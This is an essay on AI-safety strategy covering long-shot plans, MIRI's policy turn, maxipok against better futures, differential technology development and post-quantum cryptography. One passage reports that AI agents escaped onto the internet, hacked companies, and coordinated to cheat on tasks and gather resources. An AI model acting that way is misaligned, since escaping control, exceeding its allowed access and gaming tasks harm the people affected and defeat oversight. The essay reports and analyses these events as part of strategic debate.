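Outside games, it also matters how badly one loses. A *Magic* player who loses narrowly is no better off than one who loses badly, so she can sacrifice everything else for a slightly better chance of winning. In life, a drastic action might be justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points but not if it lowers it by 0.02 percentage points. "Play to your outs" doesn't distinguish between these cases, because an action can be the best available out without being justified.

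The slogan also does little to help people coordinate. One commenter imagined 100 people following it without shared leadership and expected them to do "a bunch of random stuff", often working against each other. A card player controls her whole hand, but in AI safety one group might try to build trust with developers while another tries to frighten them, even if each approach could be sensible alone. And when any one of many people can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefit is the most likely to go ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

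Collman worried most that it's much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Suppose each harmful plan does ten times as much damage as a good plan does good. If an essay inspires 95 good plans and five harmful ones, it does more good than harm, but with 90 and ten it does more harm. An essay could therefore improve most readers' thinking and still do more harm than good. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. That example isn't very reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people. Ladish's claim is also less likely to remain true if AI makes incompetent people more capable.

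### Which world should a long shot be for?

The MIRI colleague who had explained the jokes later suggested a middle position. He wanted more research that would probably fail but would help a great deal in the mainline world if it succeeded. He contrasted this with research that is a bit more likely to succeed but depends on optimistic assumptions, for example that the first very powerful systems will be safe by default. He thought both kinds deserved some effort, but that nearly the whole field was doing the second. His position also answers the worry about a field of generalists. Nobody knows which directions will work, so he hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of them, and that much of the field would then move to whichever did best.

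The rule allows a low chance of success and forbids only solving an easier problem than the one the researcher expects to face. It is hard to apply because people disagree about the mainline. A technique that works only on systems resembling today's is irrelevant if Yudkowsky is right about how different a superintelligence will be, but to someone who expects gradual progress, developing it could be the most useful work anyone is doing.

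Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the defence of hits-based giving, had a much less grim view of the default outcome. In 2023 he argued that humanity could achieve "success without dignity", avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He put the chance of this above 10% and thought the burden of proof was on anyone claiming near-certain doom.

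At the time, developers trained models mostly to predict human text, then used a small amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. He thought this might produce systems with human-like concepts and no ambitious goals of their own, because they would have few opportunities to earn rewards by deceiving people. Simple precautions might then be enough. Developers could try to provoke bad behaviour and correct it, train some AI systems to look for faults in others, or train models on their own internal states to discourage dishonesty. If safe systems came to outnumber dangerous ones, the safe ones could help people contain the others.

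Karnofsky admitted that this could fail in many ways, but he thought most successful human projects look messy up close. A mosquito net with holes can still prevent malaria. Smallpox eradication succeeded, and nobody has set off a nuclear weapon except in tests since 1945, although the arrangements for both were far from ideal.

He has not had some of the luck he hoped for. He had guessed that developers would rely more on rewarding results, and they have. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet in the first half of 2026, then hacked other companies in July, and groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These developments make his most favourable path much less plausible. His broader claim has held up better, because people discovered the incidents and survived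 them, as they would at this stage if they were muddling through. But surviving these incidents doesn't show that people would survive a similar failure by a far more capable system.

If the chance of muddling through is even 10%, a desperate scheme can make things worse. A reckless project that halves that chance lowers it by five percentage points, and it would need a 5% chance of preventing an otherwise certain disaster just to make up for the loss.

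### How MIRI changed its strategy

In the 2022 essay, Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger, and warned that fear does not suddenly make people reasonable. Within about a year, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made AI risk a mainstream subject, and MIRI found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

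This was a positive model violation from a direction that Yudkowsky had largely dismissed. It therefore supports his claim that people are bad at predicting where hope will come from, but counts against his own forecast. MIRI was also fairly well placed to take advantage, since it had spent the previous two years explaining its views at length in public.

In 2020 MIRI decided that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023 it prioritised policy and communications over research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. In 2024 MIRI said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,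 2025) proposed terms for halting dangerous advances until development could proceed without risking catastrophe.

Yudkowsky's definition of success narrowed too. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him as saying that anything short of an effective treaty to shut AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". But the anniversary statement by Yudkowsky and colleagues in September 2026 celebrated "still being alive and fighting" and called for all hands on deck. Its tone is closer to Ladish's than to that of the 2022 essay.

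MIRI remains pessimistic. It describes human extinction as the default outcome and says its past efforts failed to prevent the present emergency. International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026) reported in October that Soares had stopped saving because he believes AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. MIRI does have more money to act on its pessimism. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it has roughly tripled its financial reserves.

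The treaty campaign is itself a bet on a specific unlikely success, but it doesn't have the faults Yudkowsky described. MIRI says openly that the campaign will probably fail. The campaign tries to bring about a treaty instead of assuming one. A treaty would also help in the world MIRI expects, where superintelligence built with anything like current methods is fatal. Partial success could also be useful. Bourgon suggested that if governments wouldn't agree to a moratorium, they could at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to impose one later.

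### A test for long shots

The following test combines Ladish's distinction, the middle position and some habits Raemon recommends, such as listing the assumptions behind a project and asking what one would do if they were wrong. It works best if someone who doesn't want the project to go ahead checks the answers.

1. Write down everything that must be true for the project to help, with a probability for each item given the ones above it. Do this before estimating the payoff, and multiply the probabilities.
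2. For each item, note whether the project would make it more likely, find out whether it's true, or just rely on it. A project that only relies on unlikely things is probably wishful thinking.
3. Ask whether success would change the outcome in the world you actually expect.
4. Estimate the harm if the assumptions are false, and count it at its full probability.
5. Decide in advance what result would make you stop. If the project fails and you replace one doubtful assumption with another at the same 70%, start again from the first step.

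Suppose a company wants to build superintelligence before its less careful rivals do. Its plan depends on its alignment method continuing to work on systems much more capable than people, which has a 10% chance of happening by an honest estimate. If the method works, winning the race raises humanity's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. If it doesn't, the race lowers that chance by three points, because everyone has less time to find something better. The expected change is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 3, or a loss of 0.7 points, but executives who assume the method will work will expect a gain of 20 points.

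A second team spends the same money trying to find out whether the method would work. It expects a 5% chance of a clear answer in time, and thinks an answer would raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points, because developers could use the method if it works and stop relying on it if it doesn't. The expected gain is half a percentage point. The team's chance of getting an answer is only half the chance that the company's method works, but the team's project is the long shot worth taking, provided it does no harm if it fails and the team stops if early experiments can't tell a working method from a broken one.

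## Should strategy aim at a great future or only a safe one?

The calculations so far have mostly counted survival as success, regardless of what the surviving world would be like. If some surviving futures are much better than others, a project could do a lot of good without making survival any more likely, and a strategist who looked only at the chance of disaster would miss that benefit.

### The maxipok rule

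Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that an advanced civilisation could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so each year of delay in building one means losing an enormous amount of value. He still thought utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, because a catastrophe can destroy the whole future, while a delay loses only a small part of it. He also proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

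Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike. That makes sense if surviving futures are about equally good, because then we can only improve the chance of getting one. Bostrom acknowledged that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He thought they might, because many civilisations that start out good enough could gradually approach the best possible course.

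Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but replied that preventing catastrophe is only one of many ways to affect it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives an example in which following maxipok does harm. Terrorists with biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but make society permanently more authoritarian, lowering the value of the future by 5%. If the future is worth 100 units, removing the risk adds 1 unit and the authoritarianism subtracts 5. Following maxipok would still mean choosing the government, although it would be worth having only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

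A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, objected that most ways of permanently locking in a worse future would leave it with less than 10% of its potential value. Those would be existential catastrophes, which anyone following maxipok would already try to avoid. This is partly a dispute about words, since both sides would want to prevent the same events. But a permanent 5% loss isn't an existential catastrophe on any of the usual definitions, and MacAskill and Assadi think intermediate futures are quite likely. For example, rival groups may divide up the resources of space, and if the groups that use them well get a third, the future might have about a third of its possible value.

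### Survival times flourishing

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, compares the two aims by treating the expected value of the future as roughly the chance of survival multiplied by flourishing. Survival means that nothing happens this century to make the future nearly worthless, so a takeover by AI with worthless goals counts as a failure to survive even if some humans live through it. Flourishing is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is defined as one that only about 1 in 10,000 possible futures would beat.

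MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for survival and 10% for flourishing.

| Change | Survival | Flourishing | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Perfect safety | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Flourishing rises by a quarter | 80% | 12.5% | 0.10 |
| Flourishing doubles | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Perfect flourishing | 80% | 100% | 0.80 |

Perfect safety adds 0.02 and perfect flourishing adds 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Nobody will achieve either, so comparing small changes is probably more useful. One extra percentage point of flourishing is worth eight extra points of survival.

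In the model, the factor further from 100% matters more. For someone who thinks survival has a 10% chance and that survivors would achieve 80% of what is possible, the result is reversed, and safety is 36 times as important as flourishing. The argument therefore gives little reason to prioritise flourishing to anyone as pessimistic about survival as Yudkowsky. MacAskill's series assumes a fairly common estimate of the chance of survival, without trying to show that survival is likely, and concentrates on flourishing.

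Multiplying the two averages can also mislead, because risk and flourishing may be correlated. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing of 19%, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and flourishing of 1%. These average out to 20% and 10%, as before. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth only 1.9% of the best one on average. Preventing the catastrophe is then about a fifth as valuable as it looked. Risk and flourishing could instead rise together, for instance if very efficient AI algorithms made a takeover more likely but also let survivors create far more value. Forethought thinks this effect is weaker but admits that this is debatable.

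### How narrow is the target?

The 10% figure needs defending, because a world without war or poverty sounds like much more than a tenth of what is possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse begin the defence in *No Easy Eutopia* by arguing that even a "common-sense utopia" could fall far short of what is possible. The utopia they describe has 100 billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with thriving science, very little animal suffering and no war.

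Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value with gambles. A future is worth 50% if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A "mostly-great" future is worth at least 50%, and a near-best one, which they call a eutopia, is worth at least 90%. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 10%, it is worse than a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Most people would find that hard to accept, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that it isn't intuitive.

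Their first argument is that a single moral mistake can ruin a future that looks wonderful to the people in it. For most of the time since farming began, people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery or the subjugation of women, often without seeing that they were wrong. Future societies might create huge numbers of conscious digital beings, and it isn't obvious whether the mistake would be to treat them as property or to give them full voting rights. With full voting rights, digital beings might outvote humans almost immediately, and whatever is distinctively valuable about human life might be lost.

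If each such issue multiplies the value of the future, doing well on most of them isn't enough. Suppose the future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future in the top 0.1% has a value of at least about 0.48. The average future has roughly 6.5% of that value, and only about 1.5% of futures have more than half of it.

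These results depend on how many factors there are and whether they are independent. With three factors, the average future is worth about 15% of an exceptionally good one, and with ten, about 2%. If the five factors always rose and fell together, perhaps because a wise society gets most things right, the average would be 17%, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. The model shows how a future could score well on average and still lose most of its value, but we can't use it to predict whether ours will.

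Their second argument goes through the main theories of how value adds up.

| How value adds up | Narrow target? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to resources, with no upper limit | Yes | A perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible |
| With a limit on the value of the whole universe | Yes | Humanity's share is so small that value still grows almost in proportion to resources |
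| With a limit on humanity's contribution, counting good and bad things separately | Yes | A minute share of bad things cancels much of the good |
| With a limit on humanity's contribution, subtracting bad things from good ones first | Probably not | A large surplus of good things is enough |

If good and bad are counted separately, a tiny amount of suffering can keep the future from being mostly great. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star is enough to get halfway to the upper limit of value, and an equally large hell is enough to get halfway to the lower limit. If civilisation spreads to all 10²² reachable stars and just one star's worth of resources goes to suffering, the good side is close to its maximum, but the bad side subtracts at least half of it.

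Subtracting first avoids this but has its own odd result. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly balance many millions of galaxies of happiness, the total is zero, and adding one small utopia around a single star would make the future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible theories make a great future easy to reach. But the theories that make it hard also have strange implications. If value has no upper limit, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This is the fanaticism problem again, and anyone who rejects that trade has a reason to doubt that a great future is so hard to reach.

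A strategist who isn't sure which theory of value is right may not be able to tell whether to aim for a safe future or a great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe plan, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction, with an ambitious plan that has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia is worth 100, extinction 0 and dystopia −100, the ambitious plan is worth 60. The safe plan is worth 77 if common-sense utopia is worth 80, but only about 5 if it is worth 0.01. If there is no limit to how bad a dystopia can be, the ambitious plan may be worse than extinction.

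Averaging across these theories requires a common scale, and there is no agreed one. If every theory puts the same distance between extinction and the best future, the safe plan is well ahead. If every theory has the same overall spread of values, the plans are nearly equal, with the safe one slightly ahead. If the theories are matched at the points where they seem to agree, the ambitious plan is ahead. The ethics can therefore reverse the choice of plan, so it can't simply be left until later.

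### Would people find a great future anyway?

A narrow target can still be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Almost no arrangement of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers wanted them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether future people would steer towards a great future in the same way.

Some hope that most people will come to agree about what is good and want to bring it about, but the agreement we see today may not last. People with different goals can agree on the value of health and wealth because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, that agreement may end, and differences in values that matter little now could matter much more. Very capable AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but they couldn't make anyone want moral advice, and people tend to choose advisers who share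 their outlook.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue against expecting people to agree about morality, whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do exist, they may strike most people as alien, and people might prefer not to learn them, or might learn them and not act on them. If they don't, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same answer. For example, two people could both decide that only happiness matters and still disagree about which of countless possible experiences to create.

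Greater wealth might lead people to give more to others, because they could already buy everything they want for themselves. The evidence so far isn't encouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

The authors are more hopeful about trade. If most people want a comfortable society in the Milky Way and a minority wants to fill other galaxies with as much happiness as possible, both can get nearly everything they want. A small group with the right values could achieve a lot this way, but much less if its rivals also wanted every galaxy for some specific purpose. Trade also fails if a few people hold all the power, or if a majority bans something that only a minority recognises as valuable. Threats are even worse, because a group that doesn't care about suffering could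 threaten to create it to extort concessions from those who do. Carrying out even a few such threats could outweigh much of the good.

MacAskill used to think the future, given survival, would achieve less than 1% of its potential. Early versions of these arguments led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and after further analysis he lowered it to between 5% and 10%. None of these estimates is based on data. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising flourishing from 1% to 100% would add about 400 times as much value as guaranteeing survival. If flourishing starts at 10%, the multiple falls to 36, so moving from the lower estimate to the higher one changes it by a factor of about 11. The comparison favours flourishing in both cases, but the exact multiple shouldn't be relied on much.

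### Viatopia

People who set out to build an ideal society have often done terrible harm, and a narrow target could encourage them to force everyone towards it. MacAskill argues that nobody should choose the final destination yet. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future". Society could reach this stage without knowing what such a future would be like, just as somebody lost in the wilderness can climb a hill to look around without knowing where to go.

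The long reflection, which MacAskill and Toby Ord had proposed earlier, is one possible viatopia. In it, humanity would first make itself safe from disaster and then take its time to work out what kind of future it wants. Other viatopias might have no separate period of deliberation. MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to trade fairly and avoid war, and ways of making decisions that favor better arguments. He contrasts aiming for viatopia with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks piecemeal engineering will be inadequate when many huge problems arrive together and somebody has to prioritize them.

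Viatopia is a much safer goal than a detailed utopia, because most of its ingredients are useful even if everybody's present ideas about the best future are wrong. Some danger remains, because viatopia involves keeping a wide range of possible futures open while also making the arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Somebody has to decide what to protect from change, and a government could claim to be guarding humanity's options as an excuse to stay in power.

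A related worry is that people who expect nobody else to find the right values will try to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that an ordinary person can't gain enough power for this to be worthwhile. If nobody's values converge, a person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would improve the future by about one part in a million. If values do converge, a career that raised flourishing by the same amount would do nearly as much good, and they think a dedicated person could do better. This is a good answer for most readers, but it is much less reassuring about the head of a leading AI company or a powerful state, who might hope for far more than a hundredfold increase.

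### Can anyone improve it in time?

MacAskill considers tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would produce, the weakest part of his case. Greaves had a similar doubt about existential eucatastrophes. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research without anyone's permission, but changing the legal status of AI systems or the rules for claiming space resources requires governments to act, often together. There is also less demand for improving the long-term future than for preventing catastrophe. Forethought calculates that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all, but people have no comparable desire to spare distant generations a subtle moral error. Forethought counts this lack of demand in favour of the work, guessing that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than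 survival, but concedes that it may also make progress harder.

Forethought's main reply is that problems rarely differ as much in tractability as in importance. If each doubling of resources solves a tenth of an ordinary problem, each doubling would solve only a hundredth of a problem ten times less tractable. Solving a tenth of that problem would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Forethought thinks problems this intractable are unusual unless they are impossible in principle or nobody can think of a way to start. That is a reasonable guess about a neglected problem, but it doesn't identify any project that works. It also assumes that people know which changes would be improvements, and they may not in a case like voting rights for digital beings.

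There may also be too little time for this work. Forethought says it looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away, because new fields take years to produce results. If Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year is even roughly right, most of this work will come too late. Some questions, such as who should govern distant galaxies, could wait until much more capable AI can help answer them.

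Waiting is only safe if early decisions don't become permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think it is at least as likely that some values or institutions will become permanent this century as that humanity will go extinct. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking the copies against stored originals. Whoever first settles a star system might be able to defend it forever, since attackers would have to cross enormous distances. Even a dictator who is secure for only ten years might use that time to gain another 20, and then obtain AI that makes the regime permanent.

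Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review of MacAskill's previous book, called it contentious to claim that societies are easy to shape early on and rigid later. If nearly all changes eventually fade, improving a surviving future won't have the lasting effects that MacAskill wants. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would also weaken the case for maxipok. Only the complete end of civilisation would have permanent effects, so preventing an AI takeover would lose its special importance if the AI systems carried on a civilisation of their own.

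Mistakes could be permanent, which is a reason to prefer commitments that expire. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties on digital rights and space should lapse unless governments renew them, and that claims to resources beyond Earth should be temporarily banned. Delay can do harm too, but these measures don't require anyone to know what the best future is.

Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power is probably a better place to start, because it could improve both survival and flourishing. Suppose one project to prevent such a coup adds half a percentage point to survival and a quarter of a point to flourishing, while another project adds two points to survival alone. Starting from MacAskill's 80% and 10%, the coup project raises expected value by about 0.0025 and the other by 0.002. Someone following maxipok would still choose the second, because it adds more to survival.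 The coup project also counts as blocking, even though only about a fifth of its value comes from survival, whereas an alignment breakthrough would count as cultivating even if it only kept people alive.

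## Can the order in which technologies arrive be changed on purpose?

Differential technology development is the attempt to get defences in place before the threats they guard against. It can mean speeding up technologies that reduce a risk, slowing down those that create it, or both. It has worked a few times, mostly when the danger was easy to foresee and somebody kept funding the remedy long before it was profitable.

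During China's Warring States period, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught threatened cities how to withstand sieges, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks this may have been the first attempt to limit the harm from one technology by advancing another.

The modern version of this idea comes from Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. He argued that some people will almost always evade a ban on a profitable technology, at least if they can make it without rare materials or large factories. A few violations may not matter, but a single one could be fatal with something like self-replicating nanobots. Bostrom thought people could still affect how fast each technology developed, and perhaps the order in which they arrived. For example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to come before new biological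 weapons. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. He argues that an imperfect ban can still be worthwhile, just as the locks on his house are worth having even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar.

Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for funders and regulators, who usually consider technologies one at a time. The paper suggested that they look at a whole portfolio and ask which technologies would make others less dangerous if they came sooner. The preprint's subtitle called this a "principle" until a December 2023 revision changed the word to "consideration". The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), dropped the old name. Every version concludes that the approach requires people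 to foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and that "both are sometimes viable".

### If everything gets invented anyway

Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is the main reason to think about timing. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. The conjecture covers important capabilities, not every possible gadget. One of Sandberg's examples is the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991. If the conjecture is true, a ban on a dangerous technology can only delay that technology.

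Bans have a mixed record, and none of those Sandberg looked at worked completely. He found that they tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities (nuclear weapons), when hardly anyone wants it (human reproductive cloning), or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and very desirable, as with recreational drugs or the encryption software that the United States tried to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s.

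The conjecture concerns which technologies people will eventually have, so it leaves the order open, and the order can matter a great deal. If a dangerous technology arrives in 20 years and the defence against it in 30, with a 1% chance of disaster in each of the ten years between, the total chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Either bringing the defence forward by five years or delaying the dangerous technology by five years reduces this to about 4.9%, even though both technologies still arrive. Delaying both by five years leaves the chance at 9.6% because the gap is still ten years.

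Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Three kinds of technology can reduce the risk from another one.

| Kind | How it reduces the risk | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety technology | Modifies the risky technology | Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at a coal power station |
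| Defensive technology | Limits the harm without modifying the risky technology | Seat belts and airbags |
| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power instead of coal |

The boundaries between the three kinds are blurry, since a seat belt is also part of a car, but the kinds differ in who has to cooperate. A safety technology needs the people who run the risky technology to install it, and they may not want to. Potential victims can often adopt a defence themselves. A substitute needs customers to prefer it, so it usually has to become cheap. Alignment is a safety technology by this definition, because it changes the AI system itself. Its inventors would therefore have to persuade every developer of a dangerous system to use it.

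### When can people foresee effects and change timing?

Sandberg thinks people can foresee a technology's effects most easily when the danger comes from its defining feature. Physicists knew that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than chemical explosives long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Effects are also easier to foresee when a technology improves steadily. Anyone who had seen early language models write passable text could predict that better ones would help scammers. And if a technology spreads slowly, people can observe the harm and respond, as they did with cars. Effects are hardest to foresee when a technology is general-purpose or its main effects are indirect.

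The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably each brought their goal forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg considers them bad examples because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Ordinary funding is more likely to make a difference in an understudied field, where the first investigations teach people the most, or in a field with a standard technical core that researchers can improve. He adds that a lack of glamour is often a good sign, presumably because more of the easy gains remain. Funding something new also meets less resistance than cutting off something old, because researchers fight for threatened budgets but are happy to follow new ones.

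A well-timed technology helps only if it reduces the risk. Sandberg's ideal technology is simple, acts directly on the problem, spreads easily and gets cheaper as it spreads. It should also be safe.

### Three attempts and a failure of foresight

Solar power is the best-documented success. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped has doubled, so ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in total shipments, cut the price by about 89%. Governments and enthusiasts who bought panels before they were competitive therefore helped make later panels cheaper. If total shipments double every three years, a programme that doubles them immediately, without slowing later growth, brings every future price forward by three years.

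That calculation assumes that extra purchases cause the fall in price. Sandberg lists several reasons why they might, including practice, standardisation and better designs, but he adds that survivorship bias sometimes helps produce such curves, because technologies that never got cheaper tend to disappear from the data. Lower prices also increase sales, so causation partly runs the other way. A real programme would probably gain less than three years, but decades of support almost certainly made solar power competitive sooner. Solar power still arrived long after fossil fuels had spread everywhere. *Differential technology development* (2022), the original preprint, concludes that a remedy can still be useful that late.

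The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals shows how blocking a technology and cultivating its substitutes can reinforce each other. Governments agreed to the phase-out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which created a market for replacements, and the replacements made the phase-out much easier to accept. Bostrom used these chemicals as an example of a risk for which leaky regulation may be enough, since a little illegal production won't destroy the ozone layer.

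In the 1960s, the United States began introducing permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Many officers resented them, so the armed forces took years to carry out the government's order to install them, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Having the technology and requiring its use weren't enough while the people in charge of the weapons didn't want it. Sandberg's explanation is that safety features are often ineffective if engineers add them late, so their timing matters even within a single project.

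In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers then translated his book and used it in the project that produced the stealth bomber. The censors' job was to notice military uses, but they missed one that helped their country's main enemy. Inventors may be even worse judges, since they have a reason to think well of their work. When Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, was asked whether it would make war more terrible, he said it would make war impossible.

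Sandberg chose these cases to illustrate his points, so nobody can work out a success rate from them. They do suggest that getting a technology into use is often harder than inventing it. Solar power needed decades of buyers, the ozone substitutes needed a treaty, and the coded locks needed officers who were willing to use them.

### Post-quantum cryptography

Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve this problem quickly. Nobody has built one that large, and cryptographers have used the time to design post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems they think would be hard even for a quantum computer. It is a defensive technology because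 it limits what an attacker can do with a quantum computer without changing the computer itself.

Quantum-resistant encryption has to arrive well before quantum computers that can break the old encryption, because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The US National Security Agency said adversaries are already doing this in a 2 December press release that urged an immediate transition (NSA, 2026). A message that must stay secret for 15 years needs protection 15 years before the first such computer exists. If replacing the old encryption takes ten years, the work has to start 25 years ahead.

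In July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose a scheme called Kyber for general encryption (The Hacker News, 2024). Its standardised form is ML-KEM. Most web servers and browsers now support it, and Signal and iMessage use it, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). A lot of equipment still lacks this protection. An executive order in 2026 brought the US government's deadline for completing the switch to quantum-resistant encryption forward from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

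The defence may itself have weaknesses, and AI has begun to find them. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering. The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength, so its keys would have to double in size, which would remove much of its appeal, according to CyberScoop. HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the announcement, according to the industry newsletter qtonicquantum, although Anthropic had told them about the attack in June. Nobody had adopted HAWK yet, so the weakness was found before anyone depended on it.

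On 30 November, Anthropic published results about schemes that people already use. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's standard for signatures, are based on structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the extra algebraic patterns in a structured lattice make encryption more efficient but might also help an attacker. Critics had already worried about this, and the cr.yp.to blog (2026) warned that no expert today would advocate relying on ideal lattices, one kind of structured lattice, as the foundation of security.

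Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had believed. In a simplified comparison, if breaking a scheme of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps. If it takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps, the same doubling raises the work only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

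The real attack has a much larger exponent and is far from practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The best earlier attacks need far less computation, but they are also impractical. The standards also gain security by adding more components of size 256 rather than by making each one larger, so the comparison above doesn't apply to them directly.

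CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether an improved version would threaten real systems. It still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also wants users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. It wants standards bodies to approve more varied designs, even less efficient ones. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and told organisations to speed up the transition.

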